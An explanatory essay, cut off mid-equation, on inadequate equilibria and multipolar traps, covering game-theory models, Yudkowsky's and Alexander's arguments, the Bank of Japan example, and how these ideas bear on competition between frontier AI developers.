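# Inadequate equilibria and multipolar traps as obstacles to coordinating on AI safety

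## Coordination failures and the games that describe them

An inadequate equilibrium is a bad situation that no one can profitably fix alone. A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party gives up something they all value, because any party that kept it would fall behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, coined "inadequate equilibrium", and the blogger Scott Alexander popularised "multipolar trap". People who worry about advanced AI use the two ideas to explain why several of the companies that build the most capable AI models keep racing one another, even though they say that the technology is dangerous and that they would like to go slower.

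Inadequate equilibria and multipolar traps both involve coordination failures, which are outcomes that everyone involved likes less than another outcome they could reach by acting together. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers several models of how such failures arise. A remedy that works in one model can be useless or harmful in another, even when the two look similar.

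### Payoffs and equilibria

A game in this sense consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and their payoffs. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers being better, and it reflects everything the player cares about. If a chief executive dreads an accident, for example, her payoffs already include that dread. Money is a poor measure of payoffs. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, notes that a rational player may give up money out of concern for the other player's income.

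A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given set of choices by the others. A dominant choice is a best reply to anything the others might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict their choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes the equilibrium stable, but the players may still dislike the outcome. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without communicating or collaborating with the others.

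One outcome is better for everyone than another when it gives each player a higher payoff, so the comparison doesn't require weighing one player's gain against another's loss. "Everyone" here means only the players, though. When two firms fix prices, for example, both are better off, but their customers pay higher prices.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.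 Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is dominant, so both players defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

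The temptation to defect is enough to keep both players defecting, even without ignorance or suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument holds even if each player knows only its own payoffs. A player who felt certain that the other would cooperate would still defect, so neither talking nor setting a good example changes the outcome. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer with the later crop could help today and hope for help tomorrow, but he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in, so each works alone and both lose their harvests.

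Changing the payoffs does work. In the table, a defector always gains exactly 1 more than a cooperator, so any penalty larger than 1 makes cooperation dominant, provided that defectors actually incur it.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both take part. Either of them can catch a hare alone. The fable comes from Rousseau, and these are the payoffs that the encyclopedia gives for it:

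| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here nobody has a reason to abandon a reliable partner, since the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. If neither hunter randomizes, the game has two equilibria, both hunting stag or both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag, but distrust can still lead them to hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will turn up with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. Brian Skyrms describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and his book *The Stag Hunt* argues that social philosophers have neglected it in favour of the prisoner's dilemma.

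The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version of this game with two generals. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other gets 0. Peace therefore has the higher expected payoff for a general only if he thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought this problem into game theory, thought that rational players with no doubts about each other's payoffs would settle on peace (not all game theorists agree), but that a little nervousness could spread and end it. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

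Hunters can overcome distrust by reassuring each other through inspection, communication or visible preparation. Going first also works, unlike in the case of Hume's farmers, because a hunter who sees the other already pursuing the stag does best by joining in. Assurance is much harder to get in larger groups. If a hunt needs all ten members of a party, and each of the other nine independently has a 50% chance of turning up, the chance that all nine do is about one in 500.

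### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The Academy's version has two countries that dispute a piece of territory, each of which can mobilise its army or refrain. If only one mobilises, it takes the land without a fight. If both do, war is likely, and war is the worst result for both. Any numbers in that order will serve:

| | Other refrains | Other mobilises |
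|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Mobilise** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a country knew its rival would mobilise, it would refrain, so double mobilisation is not an equilibrium. It happens anyway because each country is trying to make the other yield. Schelling observed that a player can gain by worsening its own options. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops, for example, shows the enemy that he cannot retreat. If both generals burn their bridges, they fight. Schelling also described brinkmanship, in which a player raises the risk of open conflict step by step until the opponent relents.

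When nothing settles which side should give way, neither can predict what the other will do. The game has another equilibrium for this case, in which each side mobilises with a fixed probability. With the payoffs above, that probability is 50%, so both mobilise 25% of the time. If the payoff to the side that backs down rises from 1 to 1.5, each side mobilises with a probability of 40%, and the chance that both do falls to 16%. The Academy concludes that, in practice, improving the loser's outcome matters as much as limiting the winner's gain.

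Assurance backfires in chicken, because a country that is confident its rival will refrain does best by mobilising. The game is also easy to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, since the two differ only in which of two bad results a player ranks last. If a government considers humiliation worse than war, mobilising becomes its dominant strategy, and the remedies for temptation apply.

### Many players

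In 1832, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted". According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he answered that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss. The biologist Hardin (1968) made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He put the owner's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the damage at only a fraction of −1.

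Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 3, spread evenly among them. The owner bears 0.3 of the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead. The other nine bear the remaining 2.7, which economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1, loses 3, and is worse off by 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma with more players, and Hardin's remedy was likewise to change the payoffs, through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes, laws, and parking fines. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later replied with cases of communities that governed their commons without an outside authority. In either case the goal is a moderate herd, since the herdsmen gain nothing from an empty pasture.

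The economist Mancur Olson studied the opposite case, benefits that people share whether or not they helped to produce them. Farmers who grow the same crop may all want a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, each gets the higher price even without having paid dues to the lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, argues that the problem depends on group size. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Two large firms can also notice each other's conduct and bargain over it, which a million farmers cannot do.

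Punishing free riders also gets harder as the group grows. In a two-person exchange, the victim can stop cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes that when a minority of a large group supplies the good, its members cannot withdraw in protest without hurting themselves. Olson found that large groups which do organise nearly always rely on "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. For example, some unions can make membership a condition of employment. Where members differ in size, the member with the most to gain often supplies the good while the smaller ones free-ride, a pattern Olson saw in military alliances.

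Brennan and Brooks dispute the link between group size and free-riding, according to the encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that in realistic cases each further contribution adds less than the one before, so the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of people who already contribute, regardless of the group's size.

### Repeated play

All of this assumes that the players meet once. If they meet repeatedly, a player can respond to defection by defecting in later rounds. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma above cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. If each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least one half. Impatience lowers δ in the same way as a risk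 that the game will end. Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 prize with Schelling, proved a far more general result of this kind in 1959. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because perpetual defection is also an equilibrium.

By the same arithmetic, if a defection stays hidden for one extra round, the defector collects 3 twice, and δ must reach about 0.71 to deter it. More players also raise the required δ. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' example of firms that collude on price, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n* for *n* firms, which is 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. If the players know which round is last, cooperation in theory fails from the start, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In practice, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. But if a single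 move might win so much that the game stops, the threat of later punishment no longer deters defection, however patient the players are.

### The players in AI development

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, face the choice between speed and safety most directly. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Investors pay for the chips, data centres and staff, and can move their money to a rival. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, can fund AI, regulate it or restrict the trade in chips. These two governments watch each other for signs of a military or economic lead. A government can change the payoffs of the companies under its laws, much as Hardin recommended, but no higher authority can do the same for governments.

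Frontier developers choose between racing, which means developing capabilities at full speed, and pacing, which means limiting that speed so that safety work keeps up. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, studying how to make it behave as intended, guarding it against theft, and holding it back when the results are bad. It takes researchers, computing power and time that could go into the next model. The developer gives up those resources, while much of the benefit of an avoided disaster goes to people outside the company. On Olson's reasoning, coordination is easier because frontier developers are few enough to watch and bargain with one another. The billions of people who would suffer from an accident are much harder to organise.

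The game depends on how each developer ranks the possible outcomes. A developer that would race even if it were sure its rivals would slow down is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too is in a stag hunt. One that would rather slow down than race a rival that won't is playing chicken. Developers may rank the outcomes differently, and a single one that will race whatever happens can be enough to make the others race in a stag hunt, because each one's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

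## What an inadequate equilibrium is

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety nonprofit, but he developed the idea of an inadequate equilibrium to answer a more general question. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions that already have the job. Yudkowsky answers that it depends on their incentives. An outsider who thinks he has found a mistake is probably wrong if the system rewards people well for finding mistakes. Without such rewards, a mistake that many people can see may last for decades.

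### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

A market price is efficient relative to a person who can't predict its average movement. The share prices of large companies are close to efficient. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, describes funds that hire physicists to look for pricing errors. Anyone who finds a 1% error stands to make a billion dollars, and their trades would correct the price. An amateur who thinks Microsoft is underpriced should therefore doubt himself first. Efficiency has nothing to do with fairness, and an efficient price can still halve tomorrow if the news is bad enough.

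House prices can be inefficient in a way that nobody can profit from. An investor who expects a share to fall can borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less, and these sales push the price down. He can't do that with a house. Yudkowsky imagines a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who believe that prices only go up. They bid against one another until half of them give up. Ten thousand fund managers may foresee the crash, but they can only decline to buy. Such a market is inexploitable, meaning an individual can't profit from it even when he correctly sees what is wrong. Underpriced houses are much rarer, because any of those managers could buy one.

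A system is adequate at doing a particular good at a particular price if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do it. Yudkowsky's example is a medical system that is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, meaning that nobody has left an opportunity that good unused. Unlike inexploitability, which concerns a single resource such as money, adequacy always concerns a rate at which people could turn one thing into another, such as dollars into lives. A system is inadequate at a given rate if its members could achieve that rate and don't. Yudkowsky is interested in cases where many members would like to achieve it but something about the system prevents them.

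### Free energy

Yudkowsky uses an analogy from biology to explain how a system can be both inexploitable and badly inadequate. In a crowded ecosystem, organisms eat whatever energy is available, so no free energy is left. In a stock market, the free energy is any price change that a trader could predict. In academic research, it is publications, grants and prestige. People compete for these as hard as traders compete for profits, whether or not the competition produces anything useful.

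In Yudkowsky's toy model of research, researchers will take on any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for any project that buys enough prestige per dollar. He measures prestige in "microHawkings", after Stephen Hawking, because funders would like to see their names beside his. Projects get done when they pass both tests, so a cheap treatment that would save many lives but fails both is not pursued.

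If the funders cared only about saving lives, a single altruistic researcher could fix this system by accepting fewer citations and using the funders' money to do the neglected project. When both groups have other goals, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. Yudkowsky thinks most very large missed opportunities exist either because one body has sole control and nobody else may correct it, or because at least two parts of the system have failed at the same time.

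Reformers who see an institution doing its official job badly often expect to beat it by doing that job better. Yudkowsky calls this error the free energy fallacy. The people inside the institution are competing as hard as they can for something else, and a newcomer has to match them at that before doing the official job better gives him any advantage.

Apparent free energy can also be an artefact of the rules. During the 2016 US election, the betting site PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning while Betfair gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheaper contracts, but expected to make about $30 after PredictIt's fees, its $850 limit per contract and income tax. The gap existed only because these obstacles kept traders from closing it.

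### Three causes

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, though he admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary. He calls the chapters on these causes "Moloch's Toolbox" because "Moloch" is Scott Alexander's name for the forces behind multipolar traps.

In the first group, decision-makers would gain little, or would lose, by doing what others need. For example, central bank governors earn no bonus when the economy grows.

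In the second, the people who decide can't reliably learn what somebody else knows. The standard example is the used-car market. Honest and dishonest sellers both say their car is sound, so a buyer discounts the claim and offers perhaps $8,000 for a car that would be worth $10,000 if sound. Some honest sellers then withdraw, the average car on offer gets worse, and buyers become even warier.

The third group, to which Yudkowsky gives the most weight, consists of Nash equilibria that are worse than some other Nash equilibrium. Suppose someone builds a better classified ads site than Craigslist. Buyers and sellers won't move without each other, so everyone stays on Craigslist even if they would all prefer to move together. If they did all move, they would stay on the new site.

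That last condition separates this case from the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation isn't stable. Yudkowsky doesn't find it surprising that people fail to cooperate there, but he finds it frustrating when a better stable outcome exists and nobody can reach it. In the previous section's terms, his central case is a stag hunt in which everyone is hunting hare.

### The infants' formula

About a thousand babies a year in the United States are born with too little working intestine and need feeding through a vein. Two-thirds of them develop liver disease linked to the feeding. The formula's early designers matched the amounts of fat, protein and carbohydrate in breast milk, but they took all the fat from soybean oil, which has a different mix of fats. According to a popular book that Yudkowsky quotes, 30% of the babies on soybean oil died by the age of four. In one small trial, 42 infants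 with liver damage received fish oil instead, and three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants.

European regulators had approved the fish-oil product, Omegaven, but in 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could provide it, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. Yudkowsky explains why in a dialogue between an economist and a visitor from a better-run world, who keeps asking why nobody fixes the problem.

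Most parents have never heard of it. The few people who have can warn others, but the public constantly hears warnings and can't tell which ones deserve attention, just as used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. The case is also hard to publicize because it has no villain and involves a lot of chemistry.

A doctor who gives an unapproved formula risks her job, and a hospital that keeps her on risks a lawsuit. A hospital that fed its babies better wouldn't attract more patients, because American hospitals mostly don't publish their results. The first to publish would show patients an alarming death rate with no other hospital's rate to compare it to.

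A large, conclusive study might change the regulator's mind. But journals and universities reward the first person to report an effect far more than whoever confirms it, so a scientist who spent years on such a study would fall behind her colleagues. A journal that insisted on confirmation would lose its best submissions to other journals. A university that ignored the prestigious journals would hire people its competitors had turned down.

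Companies could seek approval in order to profit, but the process is slow and very expensive. A young company needs several rounds of investment to get through it, so each investor has to consider what later investors will think. Yudkowsky imagines a superstition that successful founders have red hair. An investor who knows it is nonsense will still avoid a blond founder if she expects later investors to believe it, or to believe that others do. The company would then run out of money because investors expected each other not to fund it.

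Legislators could change the rules for everybody. But under the American voting system, a vote for a third candidate is usually wasted, so voters choose between two parties. Journalists also treat a politician who raises an unfamiliar issue as having blundered. The politician would bear that risk herself and receive almost none of the benefit. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone else who understood the problem, cared about strangers and could start a project must have had something more important to do.

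The actual system was less rigid than this. In 2002, Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's, obtained emergency permission to use Omegaven for one patient. The regulator approved the product sixteen years later, and this didn't require a new voting system.

In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book and called this dialogue its high point, but he doubted that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. When he fought bureaucracies himself, about two-thirds of the time he found an "empty skull", a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Douglas Knight, commenting on the review, argued that the biggest obstacle to Omegaven was probably its maker's decision not to seek American approval. If so, the behavior of journalists and voters explains little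 about this case, although the cost of approval may still explain the company's choice.

One of Yudkowsky's own rules supports these critics. In his fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he points out that a given failure needs only so much dysfunction to explain it, so possible causes compete. He uses this rule against an explanation even simpler than Aaronson's, that parents don't really care about their babies. If that were true, few parents would make unusual efforts, but some drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven in Boston. The same rule should make readers suspicious of an explanation with eight or nine separate culprits, even if each behaves as he describes.

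### What the theory lets a person believe and do

Before 2013, Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. He isn't an economist, but he had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and found the Bank's critics convincing. A friend asked how he could possibly know better than the Bank.

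He replied that nobody had both the power and a personal reason to correct such a mistake. Only the Bank could set the money supply, and its governors wouldn't share in the gains. Traders who agreed with the critics had already priced the Bank's policy into shares, so he couldn't profit from his opinion, and their trades didn't change the policy. The government had pressed the Bank to act, but the Bank had refused.

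None of this shows that the Bank was wrong. Yudkowsky says it would not have been very surprising if its governors had been competent. The incentives only remove one reason to dismiss the Bank's critics, which is the assumption that somebody would have fixed such an expensive error by now. The critics still needed economics to make the case against it.

His other main example is about taking action. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters. The standard lightbox hadn't helped her, but a stay in sunny Chile had. Yudkowsky searched for studies of much brighter indoor light, found none, and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

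One patient with no control group is weak evidence for a treatment, and he wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Trying it was easier to defend, since the test was cheap and the alternative was months abroad. He didn't expect fame or money from it, because many capable people compete for those, but nobody else was working full time on his wife's winter depression.

He is less optimistic about larger ambitions. He estimates that a person might substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge of some subject between zero and two times in their life, with years of work each time. About once a year, the same person might combine existing minority views into a personal solution that beats the standard one. Most of the time, the best an amateur can do is pick a side in a dispute between experts, which takes far less work than becoming an expert.

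### Checking the Bank of Japan example

In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling and immediately grew by 2.3%, which he took as confirmation that the Bank had been creating too little money.

Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), compared this account with official figures and found that real GDP had not been falling, apart from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Japan also had no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022, although the Bank of Japan was aiming for 2%.

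The economists Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Overcoming the Lost Decades*, judged the policy's real effects modest after three years. In an earlier paper, they had put average real growth between 1993 and 2012 at 0.8% a year, which is stagnation but not decline. They had also estimated that the government's whole programme, including monetary policy, raised growth by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But according to a summary of their later work, *Abenomics* (2015), forecasters expected nearly the same level of GDP over the following five years as they had in October 2012, before the policy began.

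The Bank of Japan's own review estimated that its large-scale easing raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so if the estimate means that each year's output rose by that much, the gain is $65–90 billion a year and would take more than a decade to reach $1 trillion. The estimate may be too high, since the Bank's studies generally favour its past conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024). The Bank's massive purchases also distorted the government bond market, as Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) report in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*.

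Sumner replied to Barnett that "trillions" seemed excessive, but that the policy had clearly raised total spending and probably helped the real economy for a while. He pointed to rising share prices and to unemployment that was lower than in the previous boom. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly, so steady economic growth may hide some improvement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

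*Inadequate Equilibria* treats the Bank of Japan as a single body that could have fixed the problem whenever it chose. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023), a game-theoretic study, explains the long period of low inflation differently. After years of stable prices, everyone in Japan expected low inflation and knew that everyone else did. To change that convention, the Bank had to shift what people believed about one another's beliefs, and it failed. On this account, the Bank was itself caught in an equilibrium that it couldn't escape by itself.

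The critics were probably right that the Bank should have created more money. But the fall in real GDP that Yudkowsky described didn't happen, and his estimate of trillions of dollars in lost growth lacks support. Since the Bank failed to hold inflation at its target between 2013 and 2022, nobody knows what a fully successful policy would have achieved in those years. The example still illustrates how an expert body can lack a strong incentive to be right. It is poor evidence that a well-read amateur can tell how wrong that body is, because Yudkowsky misjudged the result even after the policy had changed.

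### The case for deferring to experts

Yudkowsky aims much of the book at what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should be very reluctant to think they know better than others. The software developer Hal Finney defended a strong version. He argued that most people would be right more often if they adopted the majority opinion on most questions, so a person should start from that opinion and leave it only for good and convincing reasons. Finding one's own view sound is not enough, because mistaken people find their views sound too. A well-known psychology study offers some support. Test-takers in the bottom half thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, while those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%, so feeling competent is only weak evidence of being competent.

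Yudkowsky objects that this reasoning gives the same answer whether the institution is excellent or terrible. He would rather examine the particular institution, make a guess and check the result. He also thinks people mistake claims about incentives for claims about rank. When he told some Europeans who worry about catastrophic risks that MIRI could avoid academia's pressure to publish, they seemed to think he meant that MIRI was more important than academia.

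One objection to Yudkowsky is that selection can make an outsider's record look better than it is. A government is most likely to try an outsider's idea when prominent experts already support it. Yudkowsky concedes this point for Japan, where Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* gave a hypothetical example in which someone proposes fifty policies, governments adopt ten, and eight of those succeed. The record looks excellent even if any expert could see that thirty of the fifty were terrible ideas.

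Another answer is that the burden of proof lies with the critic. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), reasons that if the average voter could see how to fix these institutions, somebody would have done so. Anyone who claims to see a fix should therefore have decent evidence that their judgement is better than average. Choosing which expert to trust also takes judgement, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people who look for a brave dissenter end up with a faith healer.

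His own record is mixed, as he admits. He once diagnosed his dandruff as a fungus that his dermatologist hadn't mentioned, and cured it with a shampoo from Thailand. He also took a girlfriend's first migraine for a possible stroke and thought the emergency room was being careless. After reading attacks on string theory, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle they had predicted decades earlier, and lost. He had mistaken a working field for an inadequate one. He warns readers against this habit, and in the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he worries that his arguments could cause an overcorrection.

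Both camps accept that experts are usually right and sometimes badly wrong. They disagree about whether people can reliably tell when experts are wrong, and a handful of anecdotes can't settle that. A sensible compromise is to require more confidence when a mistake would do more harm, so that hanging up light bulbs takes very little confidence and overruling a central bank takes a lot.

### Adequate compared with what?

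Everything is inadequate by a strict enough standard. A civilisation of much cleverer people would have cured more diseases by now, and every murder victim would have lived if the killer had simply not acted. Few people would say that murders show institutions have failed in Yudkowsky's sense, because preventing them all would take surveillance and force that most people would like even less.

Yudkowsky's definition avoids part of this problem by requiring a stated rate and strategies that people could follow. But it doesn't account for the difficulty of getting everyone to change together, or the harm a remedy might do elsewhere. A law that let politicians overrule the Bank of Japan might have helped in 2010, but it would also let them create money before elections, which is why many countries keep their central banks independent.

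The claim that an equilibrium is inadequate is most convincing when a working alternative already exists elsewhere. Omegaven, for example, was already on sale in Europe. For the Bank of Japan, the comparison rests on economists' estimates of what would have happened under a different policy, and those estimates differ widely.

### Applying the causes to AI safety

Yudkowsky's own applications to AI in the book mostly concern research and public discussion, not competition between companies. Before 2015, he writes, researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the study of how to design AI whose goals remain safe as it becomes more powerful. His model of researchers and funders suggests that the field could have ignored useful alignment work because it earned neither citations nor prestige, though an outsider might have inferred that there was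 no useful work to do. *Living in an Inadequate World* presents MIRI as a way around this problem. Individual donors fund MIRI, so its staff needn't compete for space in journals, but they give up academic standing.

Yudkowsky also describes an equilibrium of silence. In 2017, AI researchers often told him that they worried about the safety of human-level AI but didn't dare say so aloud. He guesses that Elon Musk weakened the taboo in 2014 by comparing such AI to "summoning the demon", because journalists waited for a backlash against Musk that never came, and others learned that they could speak. He offers no test of this explanation.

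Applying the three causes to rival AI developers extends the argument. The first cause partly applies, since outsiders get much of the benefit of a company's caution. But the company's executives would also suffer in a catastrophe, much as the Bank of Japan's governors have to live in the Japanese economy.

The second fits well because a developer knows far more about its own models than customers, regulators or competitors do. Careful and careless companies can both say their models are safe, just as honest and dishonest sellers can both praise a car. So customers can't reward the careful company, and a rival can't tell whether a promise to slow down is sincere.

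The third cause is harder to judge. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff, and an investor willing to fund a slower company may expect other investors to abandon it, as with the blond founder. The situation is an inadequate equilibrium in Yudkowsky's narrower sense if the developers are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which has no better equilibrium to move to.

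## What a multipolar trap is

The prisoner's dilemma is the first trap listed in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is about why people keep up arrangements that all of them hate. Alexander borrows his answer from *Howl*, a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames prisons, smokestacks and armies on Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor because imagining a god in charge makes it easier to notice that nobody controls these arrangements.

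### The general form

Alexander gives fourteen examples, from cancer to the United States Congress, and says they share one principle. Several parties compete for a single thing, which he calls X, and get a chance to gain more X by giving up some other value. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once every remaining competitor has made the sacrifice, it no longer gives anyone an advantage, and the value is gone. The process repeats with each new opportunity, in theory until the competitors have nothing left to trade away.

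One of his examples is a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more. If he did, he would have to charge more for his clothes, cheaper rivals would take his customers, and he would go bankrupt. His rivals may want to do the same, but without a guarantee that nobody will undercut the rest, none of them can afford to raise wages.

*Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea by Ruby and Ravid, describes scientists who compete for grants. A scientist who spends more time on applications wins money that would have gone to the others, so the others spend more time too. The total amount of money stays the same, but they all have less time for research. If they agreed to write fewer applications, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

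Some of the essay's cases don't fit this form. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Everyone hates the rules and obeys them for fear of everyone else, but nobody is competing for anything. If all the citizens stopped at once, none would have a reason to start again. This is an inadequate equilibrium in Yudkowsky's narrower sense. So is Alexander's example from science, in which no researcher wants to be the first to adopt stricter statistics, because they would get fewer striking results, though each would adopt them if the others did.

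### The fish farms

Alexander's best-known example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he first wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. A thousand companies each run one fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700.

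Then a farmer called Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The other farmers notice and begin to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
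| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farm gains $299 a month by switching its filter off, whatever the other farms do. Each switch saves $300 but costs the farms $1,000 in lost production, so together they are $700 worse off. Once more than 300 farms have switched, even the polluters earn less than the $700 that every farm earned before. They still keep their filters off, because a farm that reconnected alone would lose another $299. When every filter is off, the farms again earn nothing.

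Steve persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact to use filters. Mike then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself king of the lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. His real-world parallel is the cod fishery off eastern Canada, where no crew wanted to catch less while its competitors caught the fish it left, and the stock collapsed.

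The farms are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and the lake is a commons like Hardin's pasture. Farms that keep their filters eventually run at a loss because the water is dirty rather than because polluters take their customers. The example therefore illustrates the temptation to defect well, but it shows much less about how competitors eliminate one another.

### Rats without art

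Alexander's clearest case of elimination begins with a few rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art and spends the time searching for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. After some generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

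No rat has to change its mind for this to happen. A small reproductive advantage is enough if it lasts and the young take after their parents. Suppose rats without art begin as one rat in ten thousand and leave 10% more surviving young than the artists. Their ratio to artists then grows by 10% every generation, so they make up half the population after about 97 generations and 99% after about 145.

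Good intentions help the artists even less than they help the fish farmers. A farmer who cares about his neighbours may keep his filter on and accept a lower profit, but an artist who would never give up art still has fewer descendants than those who do.

Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, argues that this kind of selection is the essay's real subject. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma the defector gets more and the game ends, so nobody dies out and nothing keeps getting worse. In Wilberg's model, a very large population of cooperators and defectors meet in random pairs, and the payoffs decide how fast each type multiplies. If *x* is the share of cooperators, it changes at the rate

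*dx/dt* = *x*(*f* − *F*),

where *f* is the average payoff of a cooperator and *F* is the average payoff of the whole population.

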